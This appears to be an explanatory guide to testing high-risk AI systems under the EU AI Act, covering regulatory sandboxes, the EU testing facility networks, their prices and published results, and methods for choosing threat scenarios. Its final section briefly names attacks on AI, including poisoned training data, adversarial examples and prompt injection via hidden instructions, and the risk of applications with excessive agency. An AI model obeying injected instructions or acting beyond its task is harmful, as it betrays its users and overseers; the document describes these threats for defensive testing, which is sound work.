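# Testbeds and regulatory sandboxes for testing high-risk AI systems before deployment

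## What testbeds and regulatory sandboxes are, and when the law requires testing

A testbed is a physical or virtual facility for testing AI systems under controlled and repeatable conditions, such as a mock hospital ward, a closed road circuit or a computer model of a power grid. An AI regulatory sandbox is a framework that a public authority sets up, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time, under supervision and according to an agreed plan. Writers often confuse the two terms, and a single project may use both a testbed and a sandbox.

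Testbeds and regulatory sandboxes matter in the European Union because of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software that guides a surgical robot. Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops the system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or grid operator.

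Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the legal requirements. The Act does not require anyone to test in a shared facility or enter a sandbox. As of December 2026, the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

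### Four terms compared

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines 68 terms, but "testbed", an engineering term, is not one of them. Anyone can therefore call a facility a testbed, and a test report from one is only as reliable as the methods behind it. The EU co-funds several networks of test sites, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), for health, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. At these sites, a provider can run a stress test, which puts the system under conditions harder than normal use to find where it fails. The conditions usually come from a threat scenario, which describes a course of events, accidental or hostile, that could make the system cause harm.

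The sandbox does have a legal definition. It requires a competent authority, which is the public body a state has charged with applying the Act, and a sandbox plan, in which the provider and the authority agree on aims, methods, safeguards and an end date. The system must also be "innovative", which Article 3 does not define. When the project ends, the authority writes an exit report on what the participants did, found and learned.

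Real-world testing is temporary testing outside the laboratory, on real people or live infrastructure, before the system goes on the market. Its main legal effect is that a provider who meets the Act's conditions can try out an unfinished system on a hospital ward or a public road without the trial counting as a market launch. The testing can take place inside or outside a sandbox.

The last step is a conformity assessment. The provider carries it out alone for some systems, but for others it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for this role.

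| | Who runs it | Object of the test | What comes out | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed | A research institute, company or network of test sites | The system's behaviour under chosen conditions | Measurements and a test report | None of its own; the provider can use the results as evidence |
| AI regulatory sandbox | A competent authority, together with the provider | An innovative system and its fit with the law | An exit report | Supports a conformity assessment but does not replace it |
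| Real-world testing | The provider, alone or with deployers | The system in its intended use, on real people or live infrastructure | Data on performance and conformity | Does not count as a market launch if the legal conditions hold |
| Conformity assessment | The provider, in some cases with a notified body | The system against the Act's requirements | A declaration of conformity, in some cases also a certificate | A precondition for sale or use |

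A maker of surgical software might go through all four in turn. It could try the software on artificial tissue in a testbed, enter a sandbox to settle how the law applies to it, and run a supervised trial in one hospital under the sandbox plan. It could then take the evidence to a notified body, the only one of the four steps that allows it to sell the software.

### Where sandboxes come from

Regulatory sandboxes first appeared in 2016 in the United Kingdom's regulation of financial technology, according to research by Arto Lanamäki and colleagues cited in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service. Regulators in transport, energy, telecommunications and health later adopted the idea, and by 2022 the UK and Norway had opened sandboxes for AI products.

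The case for copying the model rested largely on experience in finance. Marcelin cites studies that found less legal uncertainty and more venture investment in financial technology where sandboxes existed. The briefing also credits sandboxes with better policies, products that comply with the law and safer products for consumers. A World Bank study of financial technology confirmed these benefits but warned that paperwork and limited resources could outweigh them. Because this evidence comes from finance, it is a weak guide to whether a sandbox would catch faults in a surgical robot that the maker's own tests had missed.

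The European Parliament called for sandboxes in several resolutions from 2019 on, and the Commission included them in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The version that became law in 2024 lets providers "develop, train, validate and test" a system in a sandbox, so a company can enter with an unfinished model and use the supervision to decide how to build the rest.

### What makes a system high-risk

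A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through the use its provider intends for it.

The product route to high-risk classification is based on the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. *Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets two conditions. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of these laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Guidance from the European Commission confirms that a system must meet both conditions.

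The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of robot-assisted surgery. A surgical robot is a medical device, and EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess it. The software that guides the robot's instruments is a safety component because a fault in it could injure the patient. Software on the same robot that only sorted the surgeon's video recordings would not be a safety component.

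The July 2026 amendment changed the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, this test alone would leave the classification largely to the provider. But the European Parliament and Council kept a second test, under which a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its intended purpose. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It is therefore useful for someone planning tests to consider what would happen if a component failed.

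Machinery used to be the other standard example of the product route, and older guides still use it. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Machinery Directive among the 20 product laws in Annex I. The amendment moved machinery from Section A of the annex to Section B, which already covered cars, trains and aircraft. An AI safety component in a factory robot is still classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until it does, the AI Act's articles on sandboxes do not cover such a robot either.

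An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use, whether or not any product law covers it. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. In critical infrastructure, AI is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Recital 55* of the Act explains that a failure there could endanger life and health on a large scale. One example from the European Commission is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

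Under Annex III, but not Annex I, a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk of harm. The signed text of the July amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shortens the registration form for such systems, but the provider must still register them and document its reasoning before launch. The Commission considers the fire-alarm controller ineligible for this exemption because of its role in preventing harm.

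The route also determines who checks the tests. Medical-device law requires a notified body to assess a surgical robot. Some other product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity once the EU has cited them in its Official Journal. A manufacturer that adds high-risk AI keeps this option, provided the standards it has applied also cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Under Annex III, notified bodies currently have a role only in biometrics, so the provider of the fire-alarm controller, or of a system that keeps a power grid stable, assesses its own product. Testbeds and sandboxes are voluntary, but they may be the only places where an outsider examines the evidence for those systems before deployment. A system that falls under both routes follows the product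 law's procedure.

Whether a system may be tested in real-world conditions outside a sandbox also depends on which annex covers it. The Act originally allowed such testing only for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices. For Section B, which covers cars and machines, each member state may decide whether to allow the tests, but it must first adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. The postponement does not affect these provisions.

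### The calendar, and why it moved

Under the original Act, national sandboxes were to be running by 2 August 2026, the high-risk rules were to apply to Annex III systems from the same day, and Annex I systems were to follow a year later. The amended dates are these:

- By 2 August 2027 every member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation, alone or jointly with other states.
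- From 2 December 2027 the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems.
- From 2 August 2028 they apply to Annex I systems.

The change began as the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both institutions signed the act on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

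The European Parliament and Council explain the delay in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons that precede the articles. Harmonised standards were late, and so were the common specifications and guidance that could have replaced them. Many states had also been slow to set up their competent authorities and national systems for conformity assessment. Without standards, a provider has no recognised technical way to show that its system is accurate or robust enough, and a manufacturer who hoped to assess its own product has to go to a notified body instead. But without national authorities, nobody can designate those bodies. The legislators concluded that applying the rules on time would have raised costs more than keeping the original date could justify.

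The recitals give no separate reason for giving sandboxes an extra year, but it was probably because most states were not ready. Marcelin cites an August 2025 count by Deirdre Ahern, in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 states had not announced any plans. The Commission did not publish its draft of the common sandbox rules until December 2025, so a state that wanted to meet the old deadline had to design its sandbox and train staff without those rules.

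Under the new dates, a state that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day gives the provider of an Annex III system four months to use it before the rules apply. Makers of medical devices have more time but less certainty about which requirements they must meet. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it can limit the Act's requirements there. A company that designs its test programme before then may test against requirements that will not apply to it.

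The postponement also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the new requirements. If a provider lawfully places a single unit of a high-risk system on the EU market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without further certification under the Act, as long as the design does not change significantly. For example, a fire-alarm controller first sold in November 2027 could still be sold unchanged years later. Other laws still apply to these systems, and a significant design change makes them subject to all of the Act's requirements, including conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

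## Choosing a shared testing facility

Many small companies lack access to a hospital ward, production line or stretch of public road where they can test. For those in Europe, the four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs) are the most accessible option. Some fields also have closed circuits for automated vehicles, isolated networks for rehearsing cyberattacks, or working copies of power and water plants.

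### The four EU networks

Each TEF is a network of hospitals, farms, factories and laboratories, most of which existed before the EU funded them. A consortium runs the network through nodes, which supply equipment and staff, and sometimes through smaller satellites such as test farms. Every node has to offer both remote and on-site access, according to TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities*, so a software company may not need to travel. The European Commission puts the budget of each network at €40 to 60 million and the total at over €220 million. Half comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and the rest from national and regional governments, other EU funds and the partners. The Commission counts sites in 16 member states.

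TEF-Health tests medical AI and robots. It has 52 partners at 32 sites in ten countries, and Charité, Berlin's university hospital, coordinates them. The partners include hospitals, universities and established testing organisations such as TÜV in Germany and LNE, France's national metrology laboratory.

The facilities available to a provider depend heavily on the country. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure from the Belgian node, lists a 1,600-square-metre simulation and training centre at Charité, an operating room and a motion laboratory in France, and Italian facilities for surgical robots, robotic prostheses and exoskeletons. In Belgium, the five-hospital group HUmani runs clinical studies, and the research centre Multitel has a shielded chamber for measuring electromagnetic interference. The chamber's volume is 1.5 cubic metres, which is enough for a heart monitor but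 probably not for a complete surgical robot, so a maker of surgical robots would do better to start with Italy or France.

AI-MATTERS covers manufacturing and has about 290 services, according to its coordinator, Valentina Ivanova, in Ritzau's *European testing and experimentation facilities xTEF are open for business*, a joint press release from the networks. *TEF* (Barbieri, 2025), a notice addressed to start-ups, offers trials directly on production lines or in representative settings. A manufacturer can therefore see how a robot performs with the lighting, vibration and passing workers of a real factory. Because the EU moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, the results would mostly serve as evidence under the Machinery Regulation.

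agrifoodTEF works on arable land and in orchards, vineyards, greenhouses, livestock farming and food processing, as Barbieri describes it. The Commission's seminars on the network covered nodes in nine countries, from Sweden to Spain. Some of its field trials can take place on the network's land or at a location that the provider chooses, which matters for a machine whose performance depends on soil and weather.

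CitCom.ai, the network for cities, has three regional groups (Nordic, Central and South) with sites in 11 countries. Connected Automated Driving's *AI Testing and Experimentation Facilities for Smart Cities & Communities* (2026) describes the network's three themes. POWER covers energy use, such as street lighting that adapts to demand. MOVE covers transport, including smart junctions and autonomous driving. CONNECT covers other city services, such as noise monitoring and drone deliveries. Providers can use traffic management platforms and digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a real installation.

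None of the four networks specialises in high-voltage power grids. A CitCom.ai site might be able to test part of a system that keeps a grid stable, but street lighting is very different from a transmission line. The EU has invited proposals for another facility that would build on existing energy laboratories (CORDIS, *AI Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF) for the energy sector*).

A separate project, CoordinaTEF, links the four networks. Adra, the European association for AI, data and robotics, explains in *CoordinaTEF* that the project's main task is to find problems the networks share and organise joint solutions, so that they do not duplicate each other's work. CoordinaTEF's online platform also describes services across all four sectors, so a company whose product falls between sectors, such as a delivery robot for hospitals, can start its search there.

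The EU also planned a facility for generative AI. Tiko Pro's *Testing GenAI4EU applications at scale and under real-world conditions*, a consultancy's guide for applicants, gives the original aim as at least one new TEF devoted to such systems. The European Commission had scheduled the call for proposals for the first half of 2026. In March 2026, while the facility was still at the planning stage, it replaced the call with a broader action on AI in key sectors, which includes generative AI. The consolidated work programme for 2025 to 2027 describes the task as "upgrading existing testing facilities" for generative AI (European Commission, 2026). A company with a chatbot for patients should therefore ask TEF-Health whether the upgrade has reached the node it wants to use.

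### Maturity, eligibility and price

The TEFs take systems that already work in the laboratory. The Commission places these systems at technology readiness levels (TRLs) 6 to 8, on a scale from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (an approved product in series production). At level 6, the developer demonstrates the technology in a relevant environment. At level 7, the developer demonstrates a prototype in actual operation, and at level 8, the system is complete and qualified.

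In practice the limits are looser. Health Data Hub, a French public body that gives researchers access to health data, set the minimum at technology readiness level (TRL) 5 in its *TEF-Health Call #3* (2026) and let companies declare their own level. TEF-Health reports that Sonovum, a German maker of a device for measuring pressure inside the skull, is working towards "TRL 10", which is not on the nine-point scale. A readiness level is at best a rough guide to how finished a product is, and it does not measure how often or how badly the product fails.

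Price depends on the size of the company, the node and the call for applications. Larger companies pay the list price. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which under the EU definition have fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets, pay less or nothing. The Belgian node's list from May 2026 shows the range:

| Service | Institute | Full price | Reduced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance evaluation of an AI model | Multitel | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
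| AI evaluation | VITO | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |
| Vulnerability scan and penetration test (a simulated attack) | CETIC | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
| Radiated electromagnetic interference | Multitel | €1,400–2,000 a day | €1,100–1,700 a day |
| Clinical validation | HUmani | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |

At these rates, five days of model evaluation and ten days of penetration testing would cost a small company between €12,080 and €13,580, and a large one between €16,440 and €17,940. These sums are modest compared with the cost of developing a medical device. The company would also have to pay for travel and for the time its own engineers spend installing the system and explaining it to the testers.

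Free access has more conditions. The Health Data Hub's call, which closed on 30 April 2026, made access free for SMEs established in the EU or the wider European Economic Area (EEA). No person or company outside the EEA could own shares in the applicant, which excluded any start-up with an American investor. Because the law treats the discount as state aid, applicants also had to declare that they had not received more than €300,000 in such aid over the previous three financial years. The Health Data Hub offered legal and scientific help, a secure computing space for three years, and access to French databases on subjects such as rare diseases and kidney cancer.

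Eligible companies then competed for places. A jury scored each application out of 100 on 13 criteria, with up to 30 points for the solution (its novelty, the medical need and the soundness of the technology) and up to 25 for the team and the project's maturity. None of the criteria concerned how much harm the system could do if it failed. That is reasonable for a programme meant to help companies innovate, but it means subsidised places do not necessarily go to the systems that most need an outside test.

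TEFs provide free services only while the EU project runs, and TEF-Health's project ends on 31 December 2027, according to Health Cluster Portugal's *TEF-Health*. The high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices seven months later. TEF-Health plans to keep operating from 2028, but a small company that waits for the legal deadline may have to pay full price.

### What the published tests report

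A facility's past test reports would be the best guide to its quality, but they belong to its clients. The networks mostly publish short success stories, which are useful for seeing what kind of work a node does but much less useful for judging how well it does it.

TEF-Health's *Breathing tracking model evaluation* is one of the few accounts that describe a stress test. Bee Medic, which supplies equipment to mental health specialists, wanted to know whether a camera-based model could track patients' breathing if they moved freely. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg compared several such models with people at rest and in vigorous movement. The set-up was sensible, since movement is an obvious reason for a camera to lose track. However, TEF-Health did not publish error rates, the number of participants or a comparison between the two conditions. The stated goal was to estimate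 the models' "maximum" performance in a realistic setting, but a clinician would also want to know how poorly they might perform.

TEF-Health (2026) lists eleven such stories, three of them about hospital paperwork. In *Health Force & ULS Coimbra*, a Portuguese hospital tested AI agents on a monthly administrative task for two months, with access to real infrastructure and non-clinical data. Health Force's founder said the agents had eliminated manual work, but TEF-Health gives no figures for errors or time saved. *Evalyze Pilot for Procurement Process Optimization* comes closer to a measurement, reporting that drafting time fell from minutes to seconds per document. It also gives no error count, although reducing errors was one of the pilot's aims.

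Some of the other projects involved little or no testing of the product's behaviour. TEF-Health's *CardioAI Pilot for ECG Analysis and CE Certification* describes a project for an AI that interprets electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The work consisted of correcting technical documents and quality procedures after a notified body had found deficiencies. In TEF-Health's *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI*, the research centre CETIC reviewed how a Belgian hospital prepared data and deployed its prediction software, then recommended improvements. TEF-Health does not report how often the software predicted an infection correctly. Such services can help a small company more than another test would, but someone who reads that a product has "gone through" a TEF still needs to find out which service the company bought.

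agrifoodTEF has published a more concrete result. Optronia, an Austrian company, makes a sprayer that detects plants with near-infrared sensors and opens its nozzles only where it finds them. Josephinum Research, an Austrian institute, tested it in the field, at working speeds that can reach 30 km/h. agrifoodTEF's *Optronia* reports a cut in chemical use of "more than 90%" in one place and "up to 90%" in another. The two statements hardly overlap, and agrifoodTEF does not give the underlying data.

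Even an exact figure for the chemical saved would not show how well the sprayer works. The saving is larger in a field with fewer weeds. It also leaves out the weeds that the sensor missed, so a sprayer that sprayed nothing would show a 100% saving. A useful report would give the share of weeds hit, the share missed and the weed cover at the start. *Testing of weeding performance*, from agrifoodTEF, describes a trial of this kind that Josephinum offers for weeding machines. Josephinum's staff record soil and weather, and assess crops and weeds before and after the machine passes.

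A testing facility can examine much more than the AI, as another agrifoodTEF case shows. The Belgian company Exobotic built a robot that drives itself along the borders of plant nurseries and sprays weeds, a job that takes two workers a week on a large site. ILVO, the Flemish agricultural research institute, tested the battery, the drivetrain and, in an accredited laboratory, the spraying system. agrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* says that the tests were meant to ensure accuracy to within centimetres, but gives no measured deviation. It also doesn't mention a trial in which a person stepped into the robot's path, although the robot has virtual boundaries and fail-safe systems to protect people. Exobotic delivered the first machine to a customer in Sweden at the end of 2025.

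CitCom.ai and AI-MATTERS are harder to judge from the outside. Connected Automated Driving lists smart junctions and pedestrian-flow prediction among the uses that CitCom.ai supports, but gives no results for either. A count of 290 services also doesn't show how good any of them is. A provider considering either network should ask the node for an anonymised report from a comparable project, and consider other nodes if it refuses.

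### Proving grounds, cyber ranges and plant-scale testbeds

Staff cannot deliberately cause accidents at TEF sites in hospitals and cities, but other shared facilities exist for that purpose.

A proving ground is a closed road network on which engineers can stage dangerous traffic situations. The University of Michigan opened Mcity, one of the best known, in 2015, with junctions, traffic signals and building fronts that imitate a town. A test team can send a dummy pedestrian out from behind a parked van, measure when the car brakes, and repeat the run at the same speed in the rain or the dark. On a public street, the team would have to wait for such an event, and someone could get hurt. But a proving ground has only the road users that the team puts there, so a CitCom.ai site on a real street is better for finding out how a car responds to cyclists who ignore the lights.

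Nanyang Technological University built the CETRAN circuit with Singapore's Land Transport Authority, and it includes a rain machine to simulate tropical downpours. The authority has used tests on the circuit to decide whether an automated vehicle may go on to trials in traffic on public roads, so the provider knows before the test who will accept the result.

Cyber ranges are isolated networks in which specialists can attack a system, or a copy of it, without endangering anyone else's equipment. RISE, Sweden's state research institute, runs one that also works for the TEFs. RISE says the range is responsible for cyber security in all of the CitCom.ai project's testbeds, and partly responsible for it in the products that companies test there.

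In one TEF-Health project, the RISE team tested the security of a portable monitor that sends a patient's ECG to the clinic for up to 72 hours. Its Swedish maker, Kiwok, had no penetration-testing specialists of its own. According to TEF-Health's *KIWOK*, the team attacked the monitor's firmware (its built-in software) and communication protocols, found vulnerabilities and advised Kiwok on how to fix them. TEF-Health does not disclose how many vulnerabilities the team found or how serious they were, which is understandable for a device in use. It also does not mention a retest after the repairs, and without one nobody can be sure that the repairs worked.

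A normal clinical trial would probably have missed such flaws, because no one in it would have been trying to attack the heart monitors. Testers can use a cyber range to show that an intruder could alter the ECG signal, but they need clinicians to find out whether a cardiologist would notice the change.

Faults in power and water systems can cause physical damage, so some public laboratories let researchers attack real machinery. In 2007, engineers at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that opened and closed a diesel generator's circuit breakers out of step with the grid. The generator shook until it broke apart. The experiment, known as Aurora, did not involve AI, but it showed that digital commands alone could destroy heavy equipment. No grid operator would allow such a test on its own network, so a provider whose AI issues commands to breakers has good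 reason to look for a laboratory that allows them.

The Singapore University of Technology and Design offers something similar for water on a smaller scale. Its testbed, SWaT, is a working six-stage treatment plant that fits in a laboratory. In 2016 Jonathan Goh and colleagues published eleven days of data from its sensors and actuators, covering seven days of normal operation and four days during which they carried out 36 attacks. Developers can test intrusion-detection software on these recordings without going to Singapore. But the recordings can't show how the plant would respond to the software's own decisions. An AI that closes valves needs to be tested on the plant itself or on a simulation of it, and the simulation's accuracy would need to be checked separately.

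### Making the choice

A provider can start with the accident it most fears and look for a facility that can reproduce it safely. If the software guiding a surgical robot could lose sight of an instrument when blood covers the camera, an operating room with artificial tissue can recreate that failure, but a cyber range cannot. If the provider is more worried about an intruder on the hospital network, the cyber range is the better choice. Many high-risk systems will need two facilities, and a provider that chooses a network by sector alone may overlook this. For example, TEF-Health's catalogue may lack the test a medical device company needs most, even if it offers all the others.

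A more realistic test setting gives the provider less control over what happens. Two months on a hospital's own computers will expose awkward file formats, interruptions and staff who work around the system, which few people would think to include in a laboratory test. But a dangerous event that happens once a year will probably not happen in those two months. A controlled facility is therefore the better first choice for testing rare and severe failures, while a live site is better for finding everyday problems. Controlled testing should also come first for safety, so that the provider knows how its system fails before the system comes near patients or traffic.

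Independence deserves more attention than it gets in the networks' publicity. Multitel charges the same daily rate for improving an AI model and for evaluating its performance. In the Exobotic case, ILVO provided engineering support for the vehicle and the sprayer and also tested them. Combining these roles can be useful because engineers who find a fault are often best placed to explain it. But a team that helped to build a system has an interest in its success and may overlook the same faults as its designers. The system's provider also pays for the test, or at least chooses it, and decides what to publish. The provider can reduce the problem by asking for testers who did not work on the product, fixing the protocol and pass marks before the first run, and agreeing that the full report will go to whoever assesses the system. These precautions matter most for systems that no notified body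 will examine, such as a grid controller.

Trade secrets are a common reason for companies to avoid outside testers, and the TEFs address this concern fairly well. Under TEF-Health's general terms, a company keeps the intellectual property it brings to the tests or creates during them, and it keeps control of its datasets. The details depend on the contract. The Health Data Hub, for example, leaves future rights over the product to negotiation, so a company should settle them before handing over any code.

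Patient data also need protection from the provider. According to TEF-Health, companies submit their models to the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm under confidentiality agreements, and the institute runs them on its own genomic data in a secure environment. The company receives a report. This protects the patients, and it makes a good score more likely to reflect real ability, because a company that never sees the test data cannot train its model on them. However, the company may find it harder to trace an error to the cases that caused it.

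Given the prices above, cost is rarely the deciding factor between two TEF nodes, but it can be between a TEF and a specialised facility. A small European company may get a reduced or zero price at a TEF, but would normally have to negotiate a commercial rate at a proving ground or a foreign laboratory. A low price does not make up for an unsuitable test, so a provider with little money could use a node's remote services to find the obvious faults and save its budget for a few days at the specialised site.

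Whether an authority or notified body will accept the evidence is the hardest point to settle in advance. The Commission advises that TEFs should not replace certification bodies. It welcomes expertise in ISO 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, but did not make accreditation a general condition of funding. Some facilities are accredited, including ILVO's spray laboratory, but accreditation covers particular test methods. A certificate for measuring spray patterns does not prove competence in testing the AI that steers the robot. TEF-Health's plan for 2026 and 2027 includes closer links with notified bodies and a trial of a faster certification process for medical devices. Until such arrangements exist, a company can avoid repeating the whole test by showing the protocol to its notified body beforehand and asking what would be missing. A company that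 intends to enter a sandbox can also ask the competent authority, which may use a TEF for the technical work.

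## Choosing the threat scenarios

Before booking a facility, a provider needs to know which situations to test the system in. Test teams usually list many possible accidents and attacks, shorten the list, and turn what remains into test cases they can run. For example, an emergency department might use an AI tool to flag chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a doctor looks at those images first. A lung collapses when air leaks into the space around it (pneumothorax), and the patient can die if pressure builds up. Some of the scenarios to test for such a tool come from the law.

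### The legal minimum

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also estimate the risks under reasonably foreseeable misuse and evaluate further risks that emerge from data on systems already in use.

The Act defines foreseeable misuse as any use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard, adds that misuse can be unintentional. A tired doctor who runs a child's X-ray through a tool for adults is misusing the tool in this sense. Article 9 also requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18.

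The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. It covers the risk that nobody notices a flag, because the provider could change how the alert appears, but not the risk that an emergency department has no doctor free to read X-rays.

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Finck (2025), in a legal analysis of the article, concludes that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. The cause of a disruption can be ordinary, such as a new X-ray machine whose images differ slightly from those the model was trained on.

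Article 15 also covers attacks specific to AI. It lists poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err (adversarial examples) and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must also deal with feedback loops. For example, doctors' reports may reflect the tool's flags, and a tool that later trains on those reports could learn its own mistakes.

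Neither article prescribes a method for finding scenarios. The CEN-CENELEC draft has a clause on identifying them and an annex of examples, but it lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. In practice, providers use methods from safety engineering and computer security.

### Analysing the whole system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a form of hazard analysis based on the observation that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's legs deployed as planned during the descent, and the movement produced a brief signal in the landing sensors. The software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) states that the safety assessment relied on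 methods that look for component failures, and that it overlooked a missing software requirement.

In the first of the analysis's four steps, the analysts identify the losses they want to prevent, which for the X-ray tool include a death after a late diagnosis and an injury from an unnecessary chest drain. In the second, they draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what instructs whom and what information comes back. It would include the radiographer, the X-ray machine, the tool, the hospital network, the doctor and the patient.

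The third step is to ask how each instruction or signal could be unsafe. It can be absent when needed, present when it should not be, badly timed, too short, or too long. The tool might miss a collapsed lung or flag a healthy one. It might also raise the flag after the patient has gone home, or remove it from the screen before the doctor has looked.

In the last step, analysts look for causes, which Thomas sorts by where in the control loop the problem lies. Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung goes untreated. The tool may have received a clear image and missed the collapse, or the image may have been too poor. The network may have lost the flag, or the flag may have reached the doctor, who did nothing. Combining the four kinds of unsafe action with the four places for the cause gives a grid of 16 cells, and analysts can use the empty cells to see where they have not looked. To fill the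 cells, Thomas suggests asking specialists why a component would behave as the cell describes. On one real project, this took under 15 minutes for one class of cause.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a lower cost. Thomas lists 14 applications of the newer, more formal version and reports that each revealed scenarios that analysts had overlooked. These results are encouraging, but many of the applications were theses or projects at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Thomas works. A longer list of scenarios may not include more of those that end in accidents. Thomas concedes that the formal version takes longer to teach.

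The method seems to carry over to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that the search for unsafe actions needed little change, and extends the search to the developers, who might choose the wrong clinical variables or run out of time before a deadline. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) also considers actions with inappropriate content, which suits AI well because an output can arrive on time and still be wrong.

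Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, analysed a system similar to the X-ray tool. They name five hazards, including clinicians relying too heavily on the system (automation bias) and rejecting good advice from it (algorithm aversion). The other three concern explanations, communication and misunderstandings. They deliberately left out data quality, algorithmic failures and imaging equipment, so a provider that copied their list would have no scenario about a new scanner. The boundary that analysts draw in the first step limits what they can find in the three later steps.

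### Unsafe behaviour without a fault

ISO 21448, a car safety standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A function can work as designed and still be inadequate for the situation, or drivers can misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun that blinds a camera. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazards safe and search for unknown ones.

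A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows why the choice of scenarios matters. An automated Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

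Choosing threat scenarios for a medical tool means identifying which patients within its intended use are too hard for the model. If the tool detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, patients lying on their backs are obvious candidates. When a patient stands, the air around a collapsed lung usually rises to the top of the chest, and the lung's edge shows as a thin line. When the patient lies down, the air moves to the front and the line may disappear. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* cites systematic reviews in which, for critically ill patients, ultrasound was more sensitive than X-rays taken lying down.

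The same study included only patients who had also received a CT scan, because the researchers needed a reliable reference. Their cases were probably more severe than those of routine patients, so a provider that relied on similar images would test too few mild cases.

### Attack catalogues

Unlike accidents, attacks involve someone looking for a system's weakest point, so security specialists work from catalogues of known techniques. MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, arranges attacks on AI systems in a matrix. Each column stands for an intermediate goal, such as gaining access to the model, and lists techniques for reaching it. A test team can build a scenario with a beginning and an end by following a route through the columns.

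OWASP, a community of software security specialists, publishes a list of ten risks for applications that use large language models. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It also includes excessive agency, in which an application can do more than its task requires. Most of the list does not apply to an X-ray classifier, but it becomes relevant if the provider adds a language model to draft reports, because that model might read referral letters from outside the hospital. The *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, covers attacks on other kinds of AI, with chapters on adversarial attacks and on attacks that exploit flaws in AI systems.

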